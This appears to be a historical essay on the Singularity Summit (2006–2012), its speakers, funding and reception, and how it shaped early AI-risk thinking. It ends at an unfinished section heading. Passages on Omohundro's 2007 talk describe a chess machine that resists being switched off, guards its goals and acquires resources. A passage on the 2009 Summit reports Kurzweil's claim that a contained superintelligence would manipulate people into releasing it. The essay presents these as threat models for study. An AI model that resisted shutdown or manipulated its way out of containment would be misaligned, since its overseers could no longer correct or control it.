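# The Singularity Summit (2006–2012) and the early AI risk field

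## How the Summit began, 2000 to 2008

The Singularity Summit was an annual public conference on artificial intelligence and the long-term future of technology. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, ran it from 2006 to 2012, first at Stanford University and later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The Institute then sold it to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The Institute's staff feared that a machine smarter than people could cause a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction, a danger now usually called AI risk. Hardly any scientists worked on that danger in 2006. Besides AI risk, the Summit also covered nanotechnology, self-driving cars and forecasts of when computers would become smarter than people.

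### The Institute before the Summit

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. The Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. So the founders meant to build such an AI themselves. In 2001 they launched a programming language, Flare, to help them do so, but they cancelled it in 2003.

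In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described design features meant to produce a benevolent artificial mind. The Institute came to use "Friendly AI" for advanced AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. The concern behind the term was still developing. According to the chronology in Timelines, Yudkowsky concluded between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, would not necessarily follow human morality. On a personal website, Yudkowsky later declared everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the 2001 document.

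Tyler Emerson became the Institute's executive director in March 2004 and moved it from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Before the first Summit in 2006, the Institute sponsored the 2004 and 2005 meetings of the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the use of technology to expand human capacities.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who then ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital, offered to match donations to the Institute up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. Other donors gave enough to claim the full sum. Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisors on 13 February, and by the autumn of 2009 his gifts had reached six figures, according to the press article *Calling all transhumanists*. He was already a donor and adviser three months before the first Summit, so the Institute did not find its best-known early backer through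 the conference.

Accounts differ on who founded the Summit. MIRI's archive page, *Singularity Summit*, credits MIRI itself, Thiel and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil; other accounts name Yudkowsky alongside Kurzweil and Thiel. Since Yudkowsky had co-founded the Institute, the difference is partly over whether to credit him or the organisation. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a notice from the month before the event, supports the Institute's claim by calling the Institute the "principal driving force".

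### Three meanings of "singularity"

Material for the first Summit described its subject in at least three ways. In the press release, which Yudkowsky forwarded to a mailing list (Yudkowsky 2006, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*), Kurzweil described a period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly. The printed programme defined the singularity instead as an "event horizon" past which "our models of the future cease to give reliable answers". Yudkowsky's advertised question was how people could shape "the intelligence explosion".

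At the second Summit, in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007, Yudkowsky gave a talk to distinguish between different ideas of the singularity. In the written version from the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of this view claims that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to estimate when AI will arrive.

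The "event horizon" view of the Singularity comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who by Yudkowsky's account coined the term "Singularity". In this view, the future becomes different in kind once technology produces minds better than human ones. The strong version is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do.

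The third school, Yudkowsky's own, is the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can improve intelligence, each smarter designer builds a still smarter one. In Yudkowsky's strong version, which resembles a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

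Near that threshold of one, a small difference in how well a machine can improve itself separates a modest gain from a runaway one. If every improvement leads to 0.9 others, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to ten and the process dies out. If it leads to 1.1 others, the total is about 1,280 fifty rounds after the first improvement and is still growing.

Accelerating change and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. If human engineers doubled the computing power that a dollar buys every two years, a dollar would buy about a million times as much after forty years, without any machine designing anything or improving itself. An intelligence explosion could instead follow thirty years of stalled AI research, if one program became just good enough to rewrite its own code and surpassed every human designer within months. Anyone extrapolating from those thirty years would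 have failed to predict it.

The journalist Ronald Bailey heard the talk and reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007) that Yudkowsky concluded of the three schools, "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." In the written version, this holds only for the schools' core claims, and their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, extending the then-current trend in computing to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds are predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that they would not speed up progress, which contradicts Good. Yudkowsky also complained there that people were mashing the three schools into "Singularity paste".

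The complaint was partly practical. If progress follows a smooth curve, people can predict dates but have no special cause for alarm. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, planning for what comes after the Singularity is pointless. Only an intelligence explosion makes so much depend on what the first self-improving machine is built to pursue, which was the Institute's whole subject. Yet the Institute had named both itself and its conference after the Singularity, the word that all three schools shared.

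### Stanford, 13 May 2006

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about minds and computers, hosted the first Summit in the university's Memorial Auditorium. The co-sponsors were the Institute, Thiel's Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, the design studio MINE, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group. Admission was free. Published attendance counts range from about 1,300 to more than 2,000. The event listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), gave the seating limit as around 1,800, which makes the lower count easier to believe, at least for the audience at any one time.

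Kurzweil gave the keynote. In the press release, he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2029 and that by the 2040s "our civilization will be billions of times more intelligent". The speakers after him included the novelist Cory Doctorow, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the transhumanist philosopher Max More.

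The organisers had also invited people who did not share the enthusiasm. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who had argued against re-engineering human beings in his book *Enough* (2003), gave a talk called "Being good enough" from Maine, on a life-size 3D display. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been publishing doubts about Kurzweil's ideas for several years. An anonymous attendee wrote that summer, in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, that Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed far more rigorous discussion, and added, "so far I can't see much 'science' in these ideas".

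Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, was probably the speaker with the most standing among working AI researchers. According to Science and Reason, he mostly described Stanley, the laboratory's driverless car that had won a $2 million desert race the year before, and said little about the singularity. His name on the programme still lent the event credibility, because an idea gains standing when respected people appear at its conference, whether or not they endorse it.

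### What the speakers told the audience about AI risk

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, gave the 2006 audience its most careful account of catastrophe, though only a small part of it was about AI. The press release before the event said he would ask whether superintelligence would help reduce the gravest risks. In the talk, he counted superintelligence among those risks. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", according to the transcript, Bostrom (2007), *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*.

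Bostrom sorted such disasters into sudden extinctions ("bangs"), permanent stagnation ("crunches"), narrow and disappointing futures ("shrieks") and slow losses of everything people value ("whimpers"). He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the bangs and a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks.

Bostrom quoted earlier writers who had put the total risk from all causes at 30 per cent over five centuries or 50 per cent over one, along with Bostrom's own figure of 25 per cent. Bostrom said that all these numbers were more or less pulled from a hat, and granted that people who think the risk is high are the most likely to write books about it. The case for acting did not depend on the numbers, because even a 1 per cent risk to the whole human future would deserve serious effort.

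Bostrom argued that people have little feel for scale, and cited an experiment that asked what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000, and $88 for 200,000. Bostrom told the philanthropists in the room to bear that result in mind, since even a tiny reduction in existential risk might be worth more than anything else they could buy. Bostrom admitted that "we don't really know" what to do, but listed some things to consider, including disease surveillance, asteroid mapping and, last, Friendly AI research.

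Yudkowsky's talk the same day was about AI alone. According to the summary in Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he began by placing all humans close together on a scale of intelligence that starts with the simplest animals, whereas people usually think of a scale running from dull humans to clever ones. Humans transformed the planet with intelligence from that narrow range, he argued, so a machine able to move well beyond it by rewriting its own source code could matter more than all human actions so far. He concluded, "It is the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion."

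Yudkowsky explained more clearly why it should need shaping in a short introduction he wrote for a different, smaller conference in 2007. He argued that all humans share one brain design and fill only a dot in the space of possible minds. "AI" covers everything outside the dot, so asking what AI will do is like asking what non-humans will do. The answer depends on which mind somebody builds. Yudkowsky gave a second talk at the 2007 Summit, "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and Bailey recorded one of the difficulties it raised. If the ancient Greeks had built their values into a powerful AI, it would surely have blocked a civilisation that abolished slavery and gave women rights, and building in the values of 2007 might be the same mistake.

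None of this explained why a machine with a harmless purpose should be dangerous. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist on the Institute's advisory board whose company was trying to build a self-improving system, addressed this on the second day. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) used economics to infer how such a system would behave. He argued that a program that keeps rewriting itself would become more predictable, which counts against the strong event-horizon claim.

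The first step describes a rational agent in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the term in the 1940s. In this model, which fits humans badly, the agent has a utility function that scores possible futures by how good they are for its goals, and a set of probabilities that encode its beliefs. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability.

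Omohundro argued that even an AI built out of neural networks or evolved code would tend toward rational behavior, because departures from the rational-agent model waste resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, burning fuel and gaining nothing. Someone with inconsistent beliefs about odds can be offered a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome. Evolution removes such faults only in situations that animals actually encounter. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A self-improving system would look for its own faults in advance and remove them. By the theorem Omohundro cited, a system with no such faults left must behave as a rational agent.

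Any computation or physical work uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), and having more of these resources helps with almost any goal. Omohundro derived four "drives" from this: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. A drive here is a tendency that follows from the agent's calculations and that nobody has to program in.

Omohundro's example was a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. To use invented numbers, suppose it will win 1,000 games if left running and none if someone switches it off first, and that it has a one in ten chance of being switched off. Its expected total is 900. An action that cuts the chance to one in a hundred raises the total to 990, so the machine will take that action if doing so loses it fewer than 90 games. Its programmer never mentioned survival, but in Omohundro's words, "the damn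 thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off". More hardware would let it win more games, so it also has a reason to acquire hardware and, over a long enough horizon, to go into space, where most of the matter and energy are.

By the same reasoning, the machine would protect its goal. If it were altered to prefer draws, it would win fewer games, which is worse by its current goal, so it would store copies of its utility function in safe places. Yudkowsky used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed.

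Omohundro allowed exceptions. An explicit goal can override a drive, though this has a drawback, and designers can write limits on resource use into the goals, although the pressure to acquire more would remain. Creativity might even lead to music and poetry. But the first three drives together could produce something that, from a human point of view, acts like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". Omohundro's remedy was to choose the utility function very carefully while there was still time. As guidance, the talk offered a list of human values and a call for wide discussion.

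The most doubtful step in the talk's argument is from self-improvement to rationality. Driving in circles is a waste only if the driver would rather have the fuel, and a program with shallow or short-lived goals may have no reason to rebuild itself as a consistent maximiser. The argument is stronger when limited to systems that competently pursue an open-ended goal, which will protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone designs them not to. Even this narrower claim gave the Institute a mechanism for the danger it feared, and that mechanism doesn't depend on malice or on Kurzweil's growth curves.

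Some reporters understood the talk better than others. Bailey described all four drives and drew the intended conclusion, that a relentless maximiser might well be unfriendly to people. A ZDNet writer, whom Omohundro quoted with amusement, noticed an expensive leather jacket and a man who wanted to design "a perfect humanoid robot, one that does no evil". Omohundro counted about 1,000 people and more than 40 media outlets in attendance, while Bailey put the crowd at "600 or so".

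Those people also heard plenty of disagreement. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, wanted to give machines something like a conscience instead of fixed rules. He also repeated the economist Robin Hanson's remark that corporations are superhuman psychopaths, and that we already live with them and are not all dead. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that neither world economic growth nor life expectancy showed any sign of accelerating. Kurzweil replied that the claim of acceleration was mainly about information technology. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought human-level AI was "quite likely in less than five years", or by 2012.

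### San Jose, 2008

The third Summit, on 25 October 2008, drew about 1,000 people to San Jose, according to *Calling all transhumanists*. MIRI's list of talks does not include Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro, and no title on it mentions Friendly AI or catastrophe. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, spoke on Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors. Esther Dyson spoke on personal genomics, and Marshall Brain on robots and unemployment. Ben Goertzel, by then the Institute's director of research, presented OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, which the Institute had helped to fund. The programme suggests a conference about promising technology, but titles are weak evidence of what speakers said, and Vinge, who appeared in conversation, had warned in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would end the human era.

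Kurzweil also debated two sceptics that day, including the science journalist John Horgan. Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky the same year, and the conversation went badly. Horgan recalled in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that it did so because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

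## A paid conference with eminent speakers, 2009 to 2012

Horgan's mistake was easy to make, because Kurzweil was the Summit's main attraction. At the next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009, the master of ceremonies introduced him as the reason everyone was there, according to an unsympathetic live blog by The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society.

The Singularity Institute hoped people would leave with more than Kurzweil's forecasts. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) states that the Summit "spreads our core message, raises funds" and sometimes brings in researchers. The Institute invited respected people to speak on their own subjects and included a few talks on AI risk. Press coverage and online recordings reached people who did not attend.

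The staff wrote that a record of "prestigious speakers" helped them recruit others. Their examples were Kurzweil, Norvig, Hofstadter, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby and Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica. Two of these speakers, Hofstadter and Norvig, had expressed doubts about Kurzweil's ideas.

The publicity played down the disagreement between Kurzweil and the Institute. A press release of July 2009 (Singularity Summit, 2009) advertised a conference "devoted to the better understanding of increasing intelligence and accelerating change". Accelerating change was Kurzweil's subject rather than the Institute's. The organisers also promised a chance to "network with strategic business leaders".

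### Tickets, costs and a small surplus

The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, according to *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the Institute's tax filings by a prospective donor with no ties to the Institute. The donor wrote that the Summit was free until 2008, when the Institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. But the analysis also lists income from the Summit starting in 2007, so that year's Summit may not have been entirely free.

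By 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Myers's Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* (2009). Myers put attendance at more than 800, while Ronald Bailey, covering the Summit again for Reason in *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, put it at about 900. Both figures are below the roughly 1,000 reported for San Jose the year before, although the prospective donor called the New York Summit the larger of the two. Its programme was larger, with 31 entries in MIRI's archive against 15 for 2008.

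Not everyone paid the full price, since Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, offered half-price registration to readers of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. If 800 people had paid $498 each, tickets would have brought in about $398,000, well over half of the Institute's gross receipts of $631,794 for the year. Actual ticket revenue must have been lower, but no published account gives the figure.

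Accounts also differ on when the Summit first made money. One recap implies a surplus in 2009. The prospective donor put the first surplus in 2010, but had not yet seen that year's tax filing. In a February 2011 interview, the Institute's staff told Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". Six months later they wrote in the *Strategic Plan* that it was "beginning to yield a profit", and that they hoped to find corporate sponsors and perhaps expand to Australia. A first surplus in 2010 therefore looks more likely, and it was small.

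Donations mattered far more. Thiel and two other donors gave $323,000 in 2007, more than three times the cost of that year's Summit. In the year before the February 2011 interview, the Institute took in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel.

The prospective donor still thought the Summit was a bargain. If tickets and sponsors covered its costs, any supporter or researcher it attracted was "effectively free". That reasoning leaves out the time that a very small staff spent organising a conference instead of doing research.

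### What the journalists wrote

Several reporters in New York understood the Institute's concern. Anna Salamon, an Institute researcher who had worked at NASA, gave the opening talk. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), she argued that people will build machines to solve problems beyond their own brains, just as people with weak muscles can build a crane. She warned that machines with different goals from ours might compete with us for resources, and that we would lose to something vastly smarter. Making sure the goals match, she said, would take more care than looking after nuclear weapons.

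Another speaker, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had said that the first AI might be a copy of one particular person's brain. The reporter joked that the volunteer would probably be a student who needed money, and that readers should let their robot overlord win at beer pong.

Bailey treated the danger more seriously. He explained the Institute's purpose and quoted Salamon, who called creating a friendly superintelligence the "hardest goal humans have ever tried". She compared controlling an intelligence explosion already under way to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb.

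Other coverage focused on different attractions. Myers reported that a talk on driverless cars was a crowd favourite and that two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. Scienceline's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009) introduced the weekend with thinking computers, immortality and robots made of DNA, and noted casual references to Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

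Bailey also reported that Thiel asked the audience for a show of hands on which of seven scenarios worried them most. Bailey estimated that about 5 per cent chose a singularity in which robots kill everyone, 30 per cent bioterrorism, 25 per cent a nuclear war beginning with Israel and Iran, and 30 per cent a singularity that takes too long to happen. The estimates for all seven add up to 110 per cent, so they are only approximate.

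Salamon had already spoken by then, though the printed programme listed Yudkowsky's talk after Thiel's. Thiel had labelled the robot option "Skynet", which may have put off people who took the Institute's argument seriously. Someone could also fear AI greatly but fear bioterrorism more. Even so, few people at the Institute's own conference ranked its main concern first. Thiel, its largest donor, told them that his own worry was a slow singularity.

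More people watched the recordings than attended in person. Most of the 2009 talks were online by 10 November, and the prospective donor estimated that recordings of the Summits had reached hundreds of thousands of viewers. That total is a poor measure of how many people heard about AI risk, since viewers could choose which talks to watch. A blogger at The New Atlantis, for example, recommended videos from New York that included the talks by Thiel and the philosopher David Chalmers but none by Salamon or Yudkowsky.

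In 2010 Vassar said that everyone would either be "killed by robots" or live forever, according to Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*. The best-known article about the Summit, Lev Grossman's TIME cover story "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", took up the second possibility. It appeared in the issue of 21 February 2011, according to the Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology*. MIRI mistakenly dates TIME's front-page coverage to 2010, probably because Grossman had reported on the August 2010 Summit. The article followed Kurzweil's career from a television game show in 1965 to his work on AI.

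Mic's *Human Immortality* again had immortality in its headline in 2012. The reporter did include one line from the Summit about friendly AI being "the key to saving the world", in a list of quotations that began with one about not having to die.

### How much of the programme was about AI risk

MIRI's archive lists 148 entries for the seven Summits. Of these, 127 are talks, and the other 21 are introductions, panels, debates, conversations, question sessions or follow-ups. The table below sorts the talks by title alone.

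A talk counts as "AI risk" if its title mentions the intelligence explosion, a danger from advanced AI or the Singularity, or a way of making machines safe, friendly or beneficial. It counts as "other AI" if the title mentions machine intelligence in any other form, including robots, named AI programs and plans to build or copy a mind. The rest count as "neither".

| Year | Talks | AI risk | Other AI | Neither |
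|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2007 | 19 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 2008 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 2009 | 26 | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 2011 | 23 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2012 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 127 | 9 | 34 | 84 |

About 7 per cent of the talks were on AI risk, 27 per cent on other aspects of AI, and 66 per cent on other subjects. The Institute's people gave six of the nine talks on AI risk. Yudkowsky gave three, and Salamon, Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director in 2012, gave one each. Bostrom, Hall and the roboticist David Hanson gave the other three.

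Another person sorting the talks by title under the same rule might classify several differently. Omohundro's 2007 talk explained why a chess machine would resist being switched off, but it counts as "other AI" because its title was "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky's 2009 talk, "Cognitive biases and giant risks", counts as "neither", although a reviewer quoted in Andy Ross's compilation *Singularity Summit 2009* wrote that it illustrated the "unacceptable downsides" of handling advanced AI badly. Moving both talks would bring the total to 11 of 127, still under 9 per cent. MIRI's archive is also incomplete. It omits a 2009 talk on DNA by the chemist Ned Seeman, which is listed in the programme in Ross's compilation.

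### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, who was due to speak in New York, noticed the same imbalance before the event. In a blog post, *Singularity PR Dupes?*, Hanson (2009) complained that the distinguished speakers would give their usual talks and not address the controversial claims. Only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Salamon would address them directly, and all three were in favour. Hanson expected to be the only speaker who leaned the other way, and only on some claims and in passing, since his talk was about how society identifies experts.

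To Hanson, the organisers seemed to hope that having credible people at the event would make their claims more credible, whether or not those people discussed the claims. He thought they also expected credit for holding a "dialog". He asked how common this strategy was, how well it worked, how fair it was, and how many of the distinguished speakers agreed with the organisers.

Hanson objected to how the Institute was promoting its case, but he took some of the claims seriously. He expected machines smarter than people in roughly fifty to two hundred years, most likely after engineers had learned to copy human brains into software. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that one machine or a small group would take over everything and then escape any control over its values, because this contradicts most experience of economies and innovation. But he accepted that a few powerful insights might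 conceivably put one team that far ahead, and that some people should therefore work on giving machines stable values.

Hanson was judging from the programme, and he was partly wrong about the talks. Chalmers suggested developing an AI inside a sealed simulated world and releasing it only if it proved nice. Kurzweil replied that no such seal could hold, because people would have to look inside to check whether the AI was friendly, and a much smarter mind would notice them and manipulate them into letting it out.

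According to the Popular Science coverage in Ross's compilation, Wolfram saw no immediate threat from an AI that existed only to find new knowledge, since killing people would not help it do so. Omohundro had offered an answer in 2007, arguing that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources. So at least two eminent guests discussed what advanced AI might do to people, and one of them disagreed with the Institute.

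The objection still applies to most of the programme. Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, spoke about controlling brain cells with light, so the audience would not have learned what he thought about AI risk. Kurzweil, himself a proponent of the Singularity, gave the talk called "Critics of the Singularity".

One commenter under Hanson's post seems to have been an organiser, since they mention "having set up a forum" for the speakers. The commenter thought that association with high-status people was "necessary but not sufficient to make an issue mainstream". They added that agreeing to speak implied little or no agreement with the claims, but very strongly implied that the organisers had enough status to be worth engaging with. The commenter thereby conceded much of what Hanson had said about the organisers' motives. The reply answers the charge of unfairness only if audiences can distinguish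 respect for the organisers from belief in their ideas.

Another commenter, apparently on the Institute's payroll, wanted more thoughtful academic critics at the Summit but doubted that many existed. Hofstadter spoke in 2006 and Norvig in 2007, which suggests that the Institute could find some when it looked for them.

Eminent speakers could lend the Summit credibility, as they did with the science writer Carl Zimmer. In *Can You Live Forever?*, he described arriving in New York as a sceptic. His account began with a long-haired man on stage asking whether a person uploaded to a computer would still be the same person. The man was Chalmers, one of the world's leading philosophers of mind, and Zimmer assured readers that he "was not, in fact, insane". Zimmer was tempted to dismiss the event as "half-baked science fiction", but instead went to visit brain researchers, including Boyden. None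 of them took Kurzweil's vision seriously, yet even their cautious forecasts unsettled Zimmer.

The speakers' reputations probably helped to keep Zimmer interested, though his interest was in their subjects, brains and uploading. In 2012 he joined the respected guests who spoke at the Summit about their own fields, giving a talk on viruses.

Association with the Summit could also hurt a guest's or supporter's reputation. When Aaronson (2009) shared Vassar's discount with his readers in *The Singularity*, he joked that some of them would now think him "almost as far gone" as people who planned to be frozen after death. A Berkeley doctoral student in computer science, who had not attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. This is only one student's account, but it suggests that the Institute still had a long way to go with the researchers it most needed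 to persuade.

### Holden Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky's organization, GiveWell, advises donors on which charities do the most good, and several people had asked him about the Institute. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the Institute was a strong choice for donors, but said that he would attend that year's Summit to learn more and encouraged others to go. He had first become interested in the subject through two blogs, Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, and conversations with Vassar, rather than through the Summit.

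In the comments, Karnofsky explained why the size of the danger was not enough to persuade him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, or one expected death, if he had good reason to trust the figures. But he could not reliably estimate the Institute's chance of success. He compared giving without such an estimate to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which someone demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that one can often be confident that a probability is above some low threshold without knowing its exact value. Karnofsky said he did not have even that confidence about the Institute's chance of success.

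By the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky agreed with many of the Institute's most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI could threaten human existence. But the Summit's speakers had not won him over to the organisation. He told the staff that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with it, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. He said the famous people who ought to know better mostly seemed to ignore its arguments.

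The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as impressive people who did endorse them. Karnofsky wanted to talk to Tallinn, but also asked for achievements that were hard to fake, such as patents, publications or commercially successful inventions. The staff said they were trying to publish more in academic journals. They were less sure about patents, because useful knowledge about building AI might help someone make an unfriendly one first. They called his position "a fair perspective as an outsider". In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn called the Summit valuable as a place to discuss and spread these ideas, a more modest claim than saying it showed the Institute was competent.

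Karnofsky (2012) announced on 11 May 2012, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, that GiveWell did not recommend the Institute. He thought its claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued and that the work might even increase the danger, and he questioned whether its staff were suited to it. Muehlhauser, who saw a draft, agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted that candour in the Institute's favour.

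Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk after getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He now works on safety policy at the AI company Anthropic.

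## Whom the Summit brought in

Like Karnofsky, most of the speakers who later mattered to the field seem to have become interested in AI risk before they spoke at the Summit, and through other routes. The conference gave one of them a reason to write a paper and gave two others access to a rich investor.

### David Chalmers's paper

Chalmers, the philosopher whose New York talk Zimmer had heard, wrote in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) that the invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit had spurred him to think further about the subject. He gave a longer history in "The Singularity: A Reply" (2012), his answer to the paper's critics. He had started thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory, and argued for the possibility on Australian television in 1996. A year later he came across the word "singularity" on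 the website of Yudkowsky, who was then a teenager and had not yet co-founded the Institute.

Chalmers knew of the idea before the Summit, but he had apparently gone well over a decade without writing a paper on it, and he credited the invitation with getting him to work on it again. Without the Summit, he would probably have stayed interested but might have written the paper years later or not at all.

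He thought earlier discussions had often been loose and had taken place outside universities. He wanted a version that academic philosophers and scientists could attack step by step, and he set it out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
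4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"AI" here means a machine as intelligent as a human, and "AI+" means one that is more intelligent. "AI++" is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build a successor.

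For the first premise, Chalmers argued that engineers might copy a human brain in software, and that since blind evolution produced human intelligence once, a similar artificial process might do so again. For the second, he argued that people can usually improve a technology at least slightly after it first works, and that the step from AI to AI+ requires only a slight improvement.

The argument for an explosion depends on the third premise, which relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, roughly that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. He stipulated that each generation of machines exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount, δ. After *n* generations the total gain is at least *n* × δ, which passes any chosen level if the series continues long enough.

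The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. If each were half the size of the one before, the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … would never reach 2, however many generations followed. Chalmers answered that his definition already rules out shrinking steps. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real machines could keep making steps of a fixed size. Chalmers accepted that a critic could question the premise on that ground.

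Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and biologist, heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York in the autumn of 2009 and wrote a scathing account. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and gave no positive reason to believe any of the premises. When someone asked what counted as a defeater, the answer seemed to include any human or natural obstacle. Pigliucci thought this reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless it turns out to be false.

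Pigliucci did not contribute to the journal symposium that Chalmers answered in 2012, but Chalmers's reply provides much of what Pigliucci had asked for, including the definitions above. The mouse comparison is still an analogy, not a measurement. Pigliucci's complaint about defeaters is stronger. Chalmers did sort defeaters into kinds, so the clause is not empty, but one kind is people choosing not to build such machines. His conclusion therefore describes what will happen if nothing prevents it, without giving the probability that nothing will.

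Robin Hanson also thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because human intelligence is already growing without machines. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers pointed out that at this rate people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which would at best bring them to the level of AI+ and is far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. He also gave a rough schedule to a critic who thought the brain too complex to copy soon. He allowed until 2100 to simulate brain cells and their connections, another century for whatever structure remained, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates "are not science".

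Chalmers's paper drew 26 published commentaries. Contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. By his own count, about four commentaries held that a singularity was likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea. Only three of those seven engaged his arguments in detail.

According to MIRI's list of speakers, three of the paper's four most enthusiastic contributors (Kurzweil, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber) had spoken at Summits. None of the seven firm sceptics had, and Bostrom was the only one of the nine philosophers who had. The paper thus drew academics who had never spoken at a Summit into a detailed exchange, which is close to what Hanson had complained the Summit was failing to do.

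Two of the critics said there were more important things to discuss, such as environmental catastrophe. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having perhaps a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave millions to think about the environment.

### DeepMind's first investor

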